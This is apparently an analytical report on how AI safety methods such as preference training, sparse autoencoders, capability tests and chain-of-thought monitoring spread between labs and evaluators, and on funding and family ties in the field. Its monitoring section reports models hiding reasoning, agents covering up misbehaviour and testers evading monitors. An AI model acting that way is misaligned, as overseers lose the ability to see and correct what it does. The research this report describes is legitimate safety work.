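The public accounts of the two arrangements mention no ban on hiring embedded staff, though the full contracts could contain one. Clubic reports that METR's team at Anthropic has signed binding agreements. Reuters reports only one limit on movement, a proposal to stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. In October it was still under discussion, as was a proposal to have lab employees watch embedded teams work.

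Both proposals would protect the labs' secrets, but they would not protect the evaluators' judgment, because an evaluator could still take a job at Anthropic within days of finishing an evaluation there. The limit on simultaneous work would also require METR to have separate teams for Anthropic and OpenAI, which is awkward for such a small organisation.

Anthropic has little commercial reason to object if a METR evaluator who has worked inside the company then takes a job there. Its secrets would stay inside the company, and it would gain an employee who knows how METR works. It would have much more reason to worry if she joined OpenAI. METR would lose a trained evaluator either way, so if the contracts don't already stop labs from hiring the people who assess them, METR has a reason to ask for that restriction.

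## Do safety methods spread because people move?

The histories of four safety methods suggest that labs don't usually learn new methods by hiring the people who invented them. Anthropic's founders brought one of the four with them from OpenAI, but labs began using the other three without first hiring the outsiders who had worked on them. If labs did learn mainly through such hires, a ban on hiring embedded evaluators could slow safety research.

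| Method | Early work | Adoption | Did the adopter hire an author first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017 | Anthropic, 2021–22 | Yes, two authors co-founded the company |
| Sparse autoencoders | Conjecture and independent researchers, 2022–23 | Anthropic, 2023; Google DeepMind, by April 2024 | No |
| Dangerous-capability tests and safety policies | ARC's testing team (now METR), 2022–23 | Anthropic and OpenAI, 2023; Google DeepMind, 2024 | No known case |
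| Reading models' reasoning | Several labs and evaluators, 2024–25 | OpenAI, by early 2025 | No, it hired outside authors later |

### How a method reaches a lab

A method can get from one organisation to another in at least five ways:

- publication, when people read a paper and build the method themselves
- shared code or models, which save them much of that work
- joint projects, in which staff from both organisations use the method together
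- contracts, when one organisation applies the method for another, as evaluators do when they test a lab's model
- hiring, when someone who knows the method changes jobs

Several of these usually happen at once. To judge whether hiring mattered, it helps to know whether the lab hired an author before it started using the method, and whether a competent team could have used the method with only public information. If a lab starts using a method in June and hires the method's inventor in September, the hire can't explain why the lab adopted it, but may explain why the lab later got better at using it.

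### What papers leave out

Papers mostly describe what worked. A researcher who has spent months on an idea that failed can save her new colleagues from repeating the work, but she may never have written about it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) is an exception, because it explains why Anthropic gave up trying to build language models whose neurons (the small units that make up a network) each stood for only one thing. Even when the researchers let only one neuron fire at a time, the model did better if that neuron stood for several things.

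Recruits also know which settings to try. Sparse autoencoders, for example, are a tool for finding what a model represents internally. Conjecture, a London AI safety company, tested them on artificial data where it knew the right answer, and reported the results in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. The tool found that answer only when one setting, a penalty, fell within a certain range, and the best value depended on a second setting. If the penalty was too low, the usual measure of error looked excellent but the answer was wrong, so a newcomer who checked only the error would have missed the problem.

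People can write this kind of knowledge down, but they sometimes make mistakes. When Anthropic published its improved techniques for training these autoencoders, it first gave the wrong formula for the starting values, using *n* instead of the square root of *n*. If *n* were 4,096, a reader who followed the formula would have started with values 64 times too small. A colleague at the next desk might have noticed the error at once.

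Judgment about which results to trust is even harder to write down. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes researchers being "initially tricked by promising results" for sparse autoencoders. Each time, the advantage disappeared once they had worked hard to find a good simple method for comparison. People who have wasted weeks on a false result are more likely to look for such a method than people who have only read the advice.

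Some methods also need engineering that a paper barely covers. Anthropic expected engineering to be one of the main bottlenecks in this research, and gave the example of shuffling huge amounts of training data across many machines. A recruit who has already solved a problem like this could save a team a lot of time.

### Training on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's choices between its outputs, is older than OpenAI's GPT-2 experiments. Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei at OpenAI and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind together published an influential version in 2017. They used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

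OpenAI applied the method to GPT-2 in 2019 and to writing summaries in 2020. Amodei and Brown then left to help found Anthropic, which published experiments on predicting people's preferences in December 2021. In January 2022 OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT trained with the full method. Anthropic described an assistant trained in the same way that April.

Anthropic therefore had two of the method's authors from the start. It could have used the method without them, because the basic recipe had been public for four years and OpenAI had released some of its code. But few labs had used the method on large language models, and papers alone don't explain why a start-up made it a priority in its first year. The founders had seen it work, so they probably had more confidence in it than most readers of the papers did.

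Researchers also moved between OpenAI and DeepMind, the two labs that had invented reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on the GPT-2 experiments at OpenAI, was at DeepMind when it used RLHF for a chatbot called Sparrow in 2022. Jan Leike had moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, where he worked on InstructGPT. These moves probably helped, but both labs already had the method. Meta used it for its Llama 2 chat models in 2023, after ChatGPT had shown how valuable it was.

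The method is still widely used, but it no longer dominates training. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that models used to learn almost entirely from material people had written or judged. Developers now train reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, largely by rewarding correct results. This gives people less influence over how the models reach their answers.

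### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. This is probably because the model represents more features, or recognisable patterns, than it has neurons, so it has to spread each feature across many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to separate them. In the version by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, it takes the list of neuron activations *x* and computes:

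c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of the matrix *M* is a feature, *b* is a list of adjustable constants, and *c* lists how strongly each feature is present. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The second line uses the features to rebuild the original activations as *x̂*. Training then makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first part measures how badly the network has rebuilt the activations. The second adds up the feature strengths and multiplies the sum by the penalty *α*, which pushes the network to use only a few features at a time. Cunningham and colleagues found one feature that responded to apostrophes. When they removed it, the model became less likely to write an "s" next, as you would expect if the feature helps it write "let's".

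Anthropic had suggested this general approach in September 2022. Later that year, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge at Conjecture showed that a simple autoencoder could recover known features from artificial data. Their results on a small language model were less clear, but they published early so that others could build on the work. *Minor sparse coding update* describes further work from January and February 2023.

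Conjecture's code was proprietary, so outsiders rebuilt the method and shared their own version. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, their account of the work, reports that Trenton Bricken had also reproduced the results at Anthropic. Bricken had commented on Conjecture's original report, so Anthropic learned of the approach partly through informal contact between researchers who never became colleagues.

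The Cunningham paper appeared in September 2023, with public code. Its authors were at EleutherAI (an open research group), MATS, a student group in Bristol, and Apollo, which Sharkey had joined. None listed a lab as their employer. Anthropic published its own paper on 4 October. It had trained autoencoders on 8 billion data points from a very small language model, and the one it studied most closely split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features.

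Anthropic must have started well before it could have read the September paper. It described the two projects as parallel investigations and credited Sharkey's group with focusing on the method while Anthropic was still trying several. Hoagy Cunningham joined Anthropic later, so his move can't explain why it adopted the method, but he helped improve how the company trained its autoencoders. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in May 2024), which he co-wrote, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet.

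Google DeepMind is a clearer case of adoption without a hire. In April 2024 its researchers published an improved autoencoder in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Smith and colleagues, 2024). None of the paper's credited contributors had written the Conjecture, Cunningham or Anthropic papers. Neel Nanda, who helped lead the project, had worked on interpretability at Anthropic but left before it adopted autoencoders. By 2024, anyone could read several papers about the method and download working code. The DeepMind team thanked Glen Taggart, an outsider who had found a similar improvement in parallel.

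Enthusiasm for autoencoders has since faded. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported trying to detect harmful requests with autoencoder features. A much simpler detector, a weighted sum of the model's activations with weights learned from labelled examples, was nearly perfect, even on jailbreaks it had never seen. The autoencoders did noticeably worse on new jailbreaks, and training them further on chats closed only about half the gap. The team decided to give basic research on autoencoders lower priority.

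Newer evidence is also unfavorable. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the known features in an artificial test. Conjecture had recovered nearly all of its artificial features in 2022, so success seems to depend heavily on how well the artificial data suit the method.

Researchers still use autoencoders. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released a large collection of them for Gemma 3, its family of openly available models. The collection covers every layer of models with up to 27 billion parameters, so outsiders don't need to train their own (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*). Callum McDougall had also co-written Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, but DeepMind already had the method when that paper came out.

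Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) called autoencoders a valuable tool for studying safety-related behaviour and mentioned their use in assessing Claude Opus 4.6. It also called them unwieldy, since even a short transcript can produce thousands or millions of feature activations. Anthropic's fellows tried averaging over a whole turn of conversation. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a description of the turn 77% of the time, but when it used them to pick out the right turn from ten, it was correct 74% of the time, compared with 95% with ordinary features.

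*The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* says that sparse autoencoders didn't help at all in the author's own research but are still the best attempt so far to identify the concepts a language model uses. That seems fair, as long as nobody relies on autoencoders alone to show that a model is safe.

### Dangerous-capability tests and safety policies

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could do something that would make it hard to control or easy to misuse, such as setting up a copy of itself on a new computer. In its safety policy, a lab states in advance what it will do if a model can do such things, such as strengthening its security before training a more capable model.

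Barnes's team at ARC began developing such tests in 2022 and tried early versions on GPT-4 and Claude before the models' release. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023 and thanked the team for originating the framework that inspired the policy. The team, now METR, published a general description of such policies on 26 September.

Anthropic published first, so it can't have got the idea from the team's publications, and none of the team's employees are known to have joined Anthropic before then. The two organisations had already worked together on testing Claude, so the idea seems to have spread through that relationship and private discussion. If hiring played a part, it may have been through Barnes, who had come from the labs and probably knew what kind of proposal they would accept.

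OpenAI published its version in December 2023 and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Both had public examples to copy. At an AI summit in Seoul that May, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR's list from that February covers eight companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. For the companies that published later, this public deadline explains the timing better than hiring does.

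METR says it helped propose this kind of policy and that most major developers have now adopted one. The dates support that claim, although companies with such policies can promise very different things.

Safety tests spread partly through outside reviews. In October 2025, METR published its recommendations on the experiments OpenAI had used to assess the risks of gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, together with OpenAI's response to them. METR has also contributed to shared standards for evaluations, which may help labs and evaluators with no former METR staff test models properly.

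In 2026 evaluators still ran these tests before major releases. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR supplements these tests by reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, because test results alone aren't enough to determine whether a model has become too dangerous.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Safety researchers can inspect a reasoning model's written working, called its chain of thought. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads it and flags anything suspicious so that the developer can block the action or look more closely. Misbehavior is sometimes easy to spot because the chain of thought contains phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage", which Korbak and colleagues quote.

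They give two reasons why the method might work:

- Some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing things down. In the transformer design behind nearly all leading models, information can pass through only a fixed number of layers before the model produces its next token. A longer series of steps has to go through the text.
- Models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. A monitor can catch some misbehaviour this way, but the habit may not last.

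Neither reason guarantees safety. A model could write harmless-looking reasoning while working out something harmful internally, and some dangerous actions need little reasoning.

Training could also make the reasoning less readable. The model may drift away from ordinary English if developers reward only correct answers, or learn to hide what it is doing if they reward reasoning that looks good. New designs might let models reason at length without words. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how easy their models are to monitor, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and release models. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version if later training had made the reasoning harder to follow.

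The method became practical when labs built reasoning models. OpenAI released its first, o1, in September 2024. That December, Apollo's tests for scheming, which Balesni worked on, used models' written reasoning as evidence. By March 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker had found that monitors caught more misbehaviour when they could see a model's reasoning as well as its actions. METR also published a case for readable reasoning that month.

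The paper by Korbak and colleagues came out in July with 41 authors from about 15 organisations. Korbak and Balesni still worked at evaluators, as did Jasmine Wang, who was listed at the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI later hired all three, but it already had the method, and Baker was one of the paper's senior authors. Even publication may have mattered little at first, because reading what a reasoning model wrote was an obvious thing to try once a lab had one.

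The joint paper probably did more to persuade labs to keep reasoning readable. It carried the names of senior researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so an employee who objected to a risky training method could point to people at her own company who shared the concern. In October 2025, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposed easy-to-run measures of whether people could follow the reasoning and whether it included the steps needed to reach the answer. It included the prompt, so anyone with a capable model could apply the measures.

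By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were using monitoring to help supervise their own AI agents, and outside testers had found ways round it at both companies. METR warned in October that AI agents were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. It said labs should protect the tools that record what agents do as carefully as other critical security systems. Before his dismissal, Korbak warned that OpenAI was losing the ability to see what its agents think, which suggests that the company's commitment to readable reasoning is not secure.

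### How to measure the effect of a hire

Nobody seems to have measured how much hiring speeds up the spread of safety methods, but economists have done so for inventions. In *Recruiting for Ideas*, Singh and Agrawal (2010) studied whether companies made more use of an inventor's earlier patents after hiring her. They took 3,976 patents from 1981 to 1990 whose inventors later changed companies. They paired each with a patent from the same year and technical field whose inventor hadn't moved, and counted how often the hiring company cited each.

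| Citations by the hiring company, per patent per year | Before the move | After the move | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits' patents | 0.0140 | 0.0396 | 0.0256 |
| Comparison patents | 0.0051 | 0.0061 | 0.0010 |

The numbers are small because each counts one company's citations of one patent. Companies already cited their future recruits' patents almost three times as often as the comparison patents, presumably because they hire people whose work interests them. Counting only citations made after the move would therefore overstate the effect of the hire.

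After adjusting for other differences, Singh and Agrawal estimated that hiring someone roughly tripled the company's use of that person's earlier ideas, an increase of about 202%. The journal version, *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011), puts the increase at 219%. But almost half of the increase came from recruits citing their own patents, and only about a third came from people who had never shared a patent with them. The recruits' share of the citations fell slowly and was still more than a third eight years later.

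These results suggest that hiring helps a company use an idea, but the idea may stay largely with the person who brought it. Hiring may not have caused the whole increase, because a company about to enter a new field might have used an inventor's patents more even if it hadn't hired her. Citations are also an imperfect measure of influence, partly because patent examiners add some of them.

A similar study of safety research could pair papers whose authors joined a lab with comparable papers whose authors didn't. It would count how often the lab used each method before and after the hire, then repeat the count without the recruit's own later papers. Without the count from before the hire, a study might conclude from Anthropic's 2024 work that Cunningham had brought sparse autoencoders to the company, although it had already published on them in 2023.

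Whether hiring spreads safety methods is hard to measure, mainly because labs use many methods without publishing anything about them. Anyone studying this would need the labs to say when their staff first tried a method, and why. Few moves are known, so one unusually influential recruit could also change the result. Even so, hiring probably has a smaller effect on the spread of safety methods than on that of patented inventions, because safety researchers share code and talk to people at rival organisations.

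### What can go wrong when methods spread

If several organisations rely on the same method, they may all miss the same problem. Suppose two evaluators each miss 10% of dangerous behaviours. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of dangerous behaviours will get past both. If they use the same method and it fails in the same cases, the full 10% could get past both, and their agreement would create false confidence.

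Sparse autoencoders show how this can happen. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that standard quality scores were broadly similar for trained models and for models with random parameters, which had learned nothing. A good score was therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder had found what a model had learned. Smith and colleagues suspected that the field had invested too much in the method. Many researchers in the field had read the same papers and used the same measures, and some had trained with the same few teams.

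But belonging to the same circle evidently didn't stop some of the people who improved the method from helping to expose its weaknesses. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple alternatives could match the method's apparent advantages in several tasks. Their co-authors included Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who had worked on DeepMind's improved autoencoder a year earlier.

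Researchers can find technical mistakes by comparing one method with another, but shared assumptions are harder to find this way. If nearly everyone in the field thinks a certain danger is unlikely, few people will design a test for it, and comparing existing methods won't reveal the gap. People from other fields may be more useful here than another researcher from the same fellowship.

Labs could also come to depend on the same safeguard. If new model designs made written reasoning useless to monitors, every lab that adopted those designs would lose that protection. Korbak and colleagues recommend monitoring written reasoning alongside other safety methods and warn against taking too much comfort from it.

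When evaluators share how their tests work, they give labs a chance to prepare for them, even if nobody leaks an unpublished task. Models can also learn about published methods, since developers train them on large amounts of public text. Korbak and colleagues note that a model might learn during training that its reasoning is monitored, and might then start to hide that reasoning. Keeping the methods secret would be worse, because other researchers couldn't find mistakes in them.

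Some safety methods also help labs sell more powerful models, as training on human preferences did. Dangerous-capability tests carry a smaller risk of this, but a good collection of difficult tasks can also be used to train models. Former Epoch researchers founded Mechanize to make this kind of training material. Restrictions on hiring would do little to stop labs from using safety methods commercially, since labs can learn the most profitable ones from published papers and each other's products.

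## What ties of money, office and family link labs, funders and nonprofits?

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, awarded $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, got a seat on OpenAI's board. He and one other director were to oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) justifies the grant more by this partnership than by anything the money would buy. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to encourage research on alignment and on future policy problems.

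Open Philanthropy also disclosed several personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Open Philanthropy didn't say whether he had recused himself from the decision.

The grant to OpenAI was eight times the size of Open Philanthropy's grant to MIRI, which was $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2017). Open Philanthropy argued that if AI transformed the world within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It was also comfortable with the size of the grant because OpenAI had plenty of other money, which it admitted was less true of the other groups it funded in the field. The nonprofits therefore depended on Open Philanthropy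 more than the lab did.

### Karnofsky and Anthropic

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. By then Dario and Daniela Amodei had left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Daniela, who is now Karnofsky's wife, is Anthropic's president. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported that the company hired Karnofsky in January 2025 without announcing it. He works on its Responsible Scaling Policy and other safety planning. He reports to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, rather than directly to his wife or her brother Dario, but Kaplan founded the company with both of them.

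Before he took the job, Karnofsky had been advising on safety standards for AI companies. He wrote at the time that his wife had made a legally non-binding pledge to give 80% of her Anthropic shares to charity, but had pledged none of her OpenAI shares. He said he regularly opened meetings by mentioning the conflict of interest, and might decide he couldn't work on standards at all because of it.

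The family's stake has since become very large. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists 241.4 million shares for Daniela Amodei on 30 September 2026, which may include some stock options. Anthropic went public that November at $83 a share, according to UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. At that price, her shares would be worth about $20 billion, or $4 billion after she had given away 80%. If Karnofsky recommended a safeguard that delayed a model, and the delay cut the share price by 1%, his wife would lose about $200 million on paper, including $40 million that she had meant to keep.

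Outsiders know about the household ties of 2017 because Open Philanthropy disclosed them. From August of that year it generally stopped including such disclosures in its public descriptions of grants, and it removed most of the older ones from its website. So the lack of a disclosure for a later grant is not evidence that there was no conflict.

### Posts held across organisations

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Two of its founding trustees ran charities while serving on it. Zach Robinson was chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats AI risk as a priority. Kanika Bahl was chief executive of Evidence Action, which works on global poverty and health. According to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Taps Former California Supreme Court Justice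 for AI Oversight Board*, both trustees helped appoint two directors, Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings.

The table also includes two posts reported in *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box.

| Person | Main role at the time | Other post | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Head of Open Philanthropy | Director of OpenAI | 2017–2021 | Mathews and Goldman |
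| Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano | Researchers at OpenAI | Technical advisers to Open Philanthropy | 2017 | Open Philanthropy |
| Zach Robinson | Head of the Centre for Effective Altruism | Trustee of Anthropic's trust | 2023 to around January 2026 | Blockchain.News |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action | Trustee of Anthropic's trust | 2023 to around January 2026 | Blockchain.News |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | Trustee of Anthropic's trust | Still serving in July 2026 | Anthropic |
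| Jaan Tallinn | Investor and donor | Observer on Anthropic's board | Reported in 2026 | *Who Funds the Watchdogs* |
| Unnamed researcher | Employee of Anthropic | Adviser to SaferAI, which rates labs on safety | Reported in 2026 | *Who Funds the Watchdogs* |
| Paul Christiano | Head of ARC | Director of the OpenAI Foundation | Since September 2026 | OpenAI Foundation |

Anthropic's trust has fewer links to effective altruism than it had in 2023. When the economist Ben Bernanke joined in July 2026, Anthropic described the four trustees' experience as covering global health, national security, law, policy and economics. The trustees hold no shares in the company and are paid only for their time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic puts the man who steered the Fed through 2008* (2026). But the change may have left the trust with less knowledge of AI risk. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, on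 the company's prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks designed for good governance rather than AI safety.

### How much of the money comes from Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report published by KSL. That total covers global health, animal welfare and the effective altruism movement as well as AI safety, so we can't use it to work out how much of the safety field's money comes from Coefficient Giving.

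*Who Funds the Watchdogs* uses the widely cited figure of $336 million in two incompatible ways. It first gives $336 million as Coefficient Giving's funding for AI safety research since 2017, or 30 to 40% of all tracked funding. Later, it gives the same figure as the funder's spending on all causes since 2011. The second use can't be right if Coefficient Giving's total spending is over $8 billion. It also conflicts with the article's calculation that a pledge of $37.8 billion is roughly seven times as large, since that pledge would be about 112 times $336 million.

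The first version could still be correct, but nobody can check the percentage without the total. If $336 million were 30 to 40% of all AI safety funding, the total would be between $840 million and $1.1 billion. The article doesn't show where such a total comes from. It mentions two other large funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, but Longview runs pooled funds for other donors, so adding the funders' totals could count some money twice.

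A usable figure for Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding would be its grants to the field in one year, taken from its database, divided by all funders' grants to the field that year. Without that calculation, it's safer to call Coefficient Giving the largest philanthropic funder than to give a percentage.

A nonprofit's independence depends more on who funds it than on who funds the field as a whole. A group that gets 80% of its income from one donor has a problem even if that donor provides only 5% of the field's money. The article reports that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety received nearly half its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy between 2022 and 2023. It also cites the fall in Redwood Research's revenue, from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, as a sign of how fragile the funding is.

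Redwood's income figures are easy to misread because American nonprofits often record a grant that covers several years as income in the year the donor promises it. A year of huge income followed by a year of little or none may just mean that Redwood was spending money it already had. The figures are also hard to reconcile. The article says Redwood's assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. If those years were 2023 and 2024, Redwood must have spent about $15.5 million in total, yet its reported expenses for 2024 were only $2.9 million. It may have spent over four times as much in 2023, or paid off a debt, or one of the figures may be wrong. Redwood's tax filings should show which explanation is correct.

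Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, also had a financial tie to Anthropic. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was an early investor. KSL reports that a spokesperson told the New York Times the couple moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. The nonprofit may still gain when Anthropic's shares rise. The couple haven't named it, so outsiders can't tell whether it funds groups that assess Anthropic.

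### Investors who also fund safety work

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has backed both Anthropic and people who evaluate it. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that he led Anthropic's first big funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. He is also the main funder of SaferAI and backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has given out $150 million since 2019.

SaferAI scores twelve AI companies on 65 criteria. Anthropic consistently comes first, as an investor in Anthropic would like, but SaferAI has cut its score from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. The article mentions three cuts but gives scores for only two. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on how it calculates the ratings. The article found no published SaferAI policy on disclosing conflicts of interest. SaferAI does publish its ratings method, so readers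 can at least check whether Anthropic's lead follows from the criteria.

Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, invested $500 million in Anthropic while he was backing efforts to reduce AI risk. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its stake later sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying customers, according to Mathews and Goldman. Safety groups that had counted on his donations lost a funder for reasons unrelated to their work.

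### What Anthropic's share sale adds

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The amounts that the company, its founders and its employees plan to give away are far larger than anything the field has seen:

| Planned gift | Estimated value | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the seven founders' shares | $112 billion | The founders |
| 5% of the company, for the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion | The fund |
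| Shares pledged by employees | $23 billion | The employees |
| Anthropic's matching of employees' gifts | $53 billion | Follows the employees' gifts |

The first figure comes from KSL and uses the offer price of $83. The other three come from TechCrunch, as relayed by UA.News, and total $156 billion. At least the fund's value assumes a share price of about $95. If all three do, they would total about $136 billion at the offer price. The shares had fallen below the offer price by 24 November, according to *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, a Swedish report from Dagens PS.

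Safety groups won't get most of this money soon, and may never get it. Many employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Dagens PS points out that the founders can withdraw their pledges, which are voluntary. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that employees' money will probably go to AI safety and to groups linked with effective altruism, but many of the groups linked with effective altruism work on malaria or farm animals.

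But even a small share would change the field. If 5% of the employees' pledges and the matching money went to AI safety over ten years, the field would receive about $380 million a year. If the $336 million figure is right, that is more in one year than Coefficient Giving has given the field since 2017.

Some donors already take into account the money that Anthropic's staff are expected to give. In Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, a donor named Kaufman reasons that his dollars are worth more to charities now than they will be once that giving starts. Transformer disclosed that Kaufman had donated to its publisher, so reporters can share donors with the field they cover.

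The Financial Times counted more than 60 current and former Anthropic staff who had promised at least 10% of their income through Giving What We Can, an organisation linked with effective altruism. Even if all 60 still worked there, they would be about 1% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees. Many others may give without signing anything, but such a small share is a reason not to assume that everyone at Anthropic supports the same causes.

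The pledges also affect who controls Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, a special class of shares gives employees votes on certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. He reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. An employee who pledges shares to safety nonprofits therefore gains some say over the lab those nonprofits study.

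### From Coefficient Giving to METR

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators who examined the Hugging Face attack, used to work at Coefficient Giving, where she helped decide which AI safety projects got grants. METR now lists her as technical staff.

A former grantmaker has no salary or shares from a lab to protect, and she has experience judging many groups' research plans. Her old job would be a problem mainly if METR asked her to assess work she had funded, or if it applied to her former colleagues for money. METR doesn't name Coefficient Giving as a donor, but its donor list is incomplete. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that METR's predecessor, the team at ARC, received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022.

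Carlsmith and Finnveden left the same funder, Carlsmith for Anthropic and Finnveden for Redwood. They might still hear about the funder's plans from friends there, which could help a nonprofit write a better application. This advantage is hard for outsiders to see because it wouldn't appear in a grants database.

### How METR and Apollo pay their way

METR relies on donations but accepts none from frontier labs or their employees. Suppose an Anthropic engineer gives an evaluator $5 million a year, a quarter of its budget. Even if she never comments on its reports, its managers might wonder whether a harsh one would upset her. METR's rule removes that worry. It also covers gifts made at an employee's direction, so an engineer can't get around it by putting her shares in a charitable fund and recommending that the fund give to METR.

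METR's rule on donations from lab employees used to be looser. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as it excluded senior decision-makers and got less than half of its funding this way. She also wrote that fundraising limited METR's hiring to some degree, because it had to compete with the labs' rapidly rising pay. METR has since tightened the rule and still raised more than ever, so refusing these gifts hasn't done it serious harm. But METR will forgo more money from 2027, when Anthropic's staff can sell their shares and may become some of the field's richest donors.

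The published rule applies to employees, not to investors. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn backs, for recommending grants to it. His link to Anthropic is much less direct than an employee's. METR also has many other donors, including Pew, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, and says on its donation page that this variety helps keep its evaluations independent. If one of ten equal donors objected to a report and left, METR would lose a tenth of its income and could carry on.

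Anthropic's wealth could also reach METR indirectly. Suppose a foundation with no ties to labs gives $5 million to a safety nonprofit. Anthropic's employees then offer that nonprofit the same amount, so the foundation moves its grant to METR. METR has followed its rule, but it has $5 million more because Anthropic did well. This is much less worrying than a direct gift, since the employees couldn't punish METR by taking their money back from the nonprofit.

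Apollo Research says that it charges its clients, but that its norms bar it from accepting grants or investments from any organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and from doing work that would misrepresent its research. The ban on investments matters more now that Apollo is becoming a for-profit company, because a lab that owned a stake would share in its profits and might have a say in how it was run.

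Charging labs a market price also has advantages over working for free. Donors don't have to subsidise companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and Apollo can hire more people when labs want more tests. The fee doesn't depend on the result, so a lab can't pay extra for a good report, but it can decide not to hire Apollo again. If one lab provided a third of Apollo's income, an unfavourable report could put that income at risk, even if every contract had been fair. Apollo seems to regard payment by its clients as temporary, since it asks for this only until the field has developed better arrangements.

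METR relies on donations rather than fees, which protects it better from the companies it assesses, but it has to keep persuading donors to pay for work that those companies could easily afford. The UK AI Security Institute is publicly funded, so it needs neither fees nor donations, but a government that wants labs to invest in Britain may also want to stay on good terms with them. The institute, another of the main evaluators, is one of METR's funders.

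## Is AI safety one interlocking network?

Critics often point to these shared jobs, donors and households and call AI safety a single network. They may mean that its members are closely connected, that they think alike, or that they act together for someone's benefit. Evidence for one claim can be weak evidence for the others. For example, the surgeons in a small town may have trained together and may all agree that smoking is dangerous, but an accusation of price fixing would still require evidence that they had colluded on prices.

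### Accusations from opposite sides

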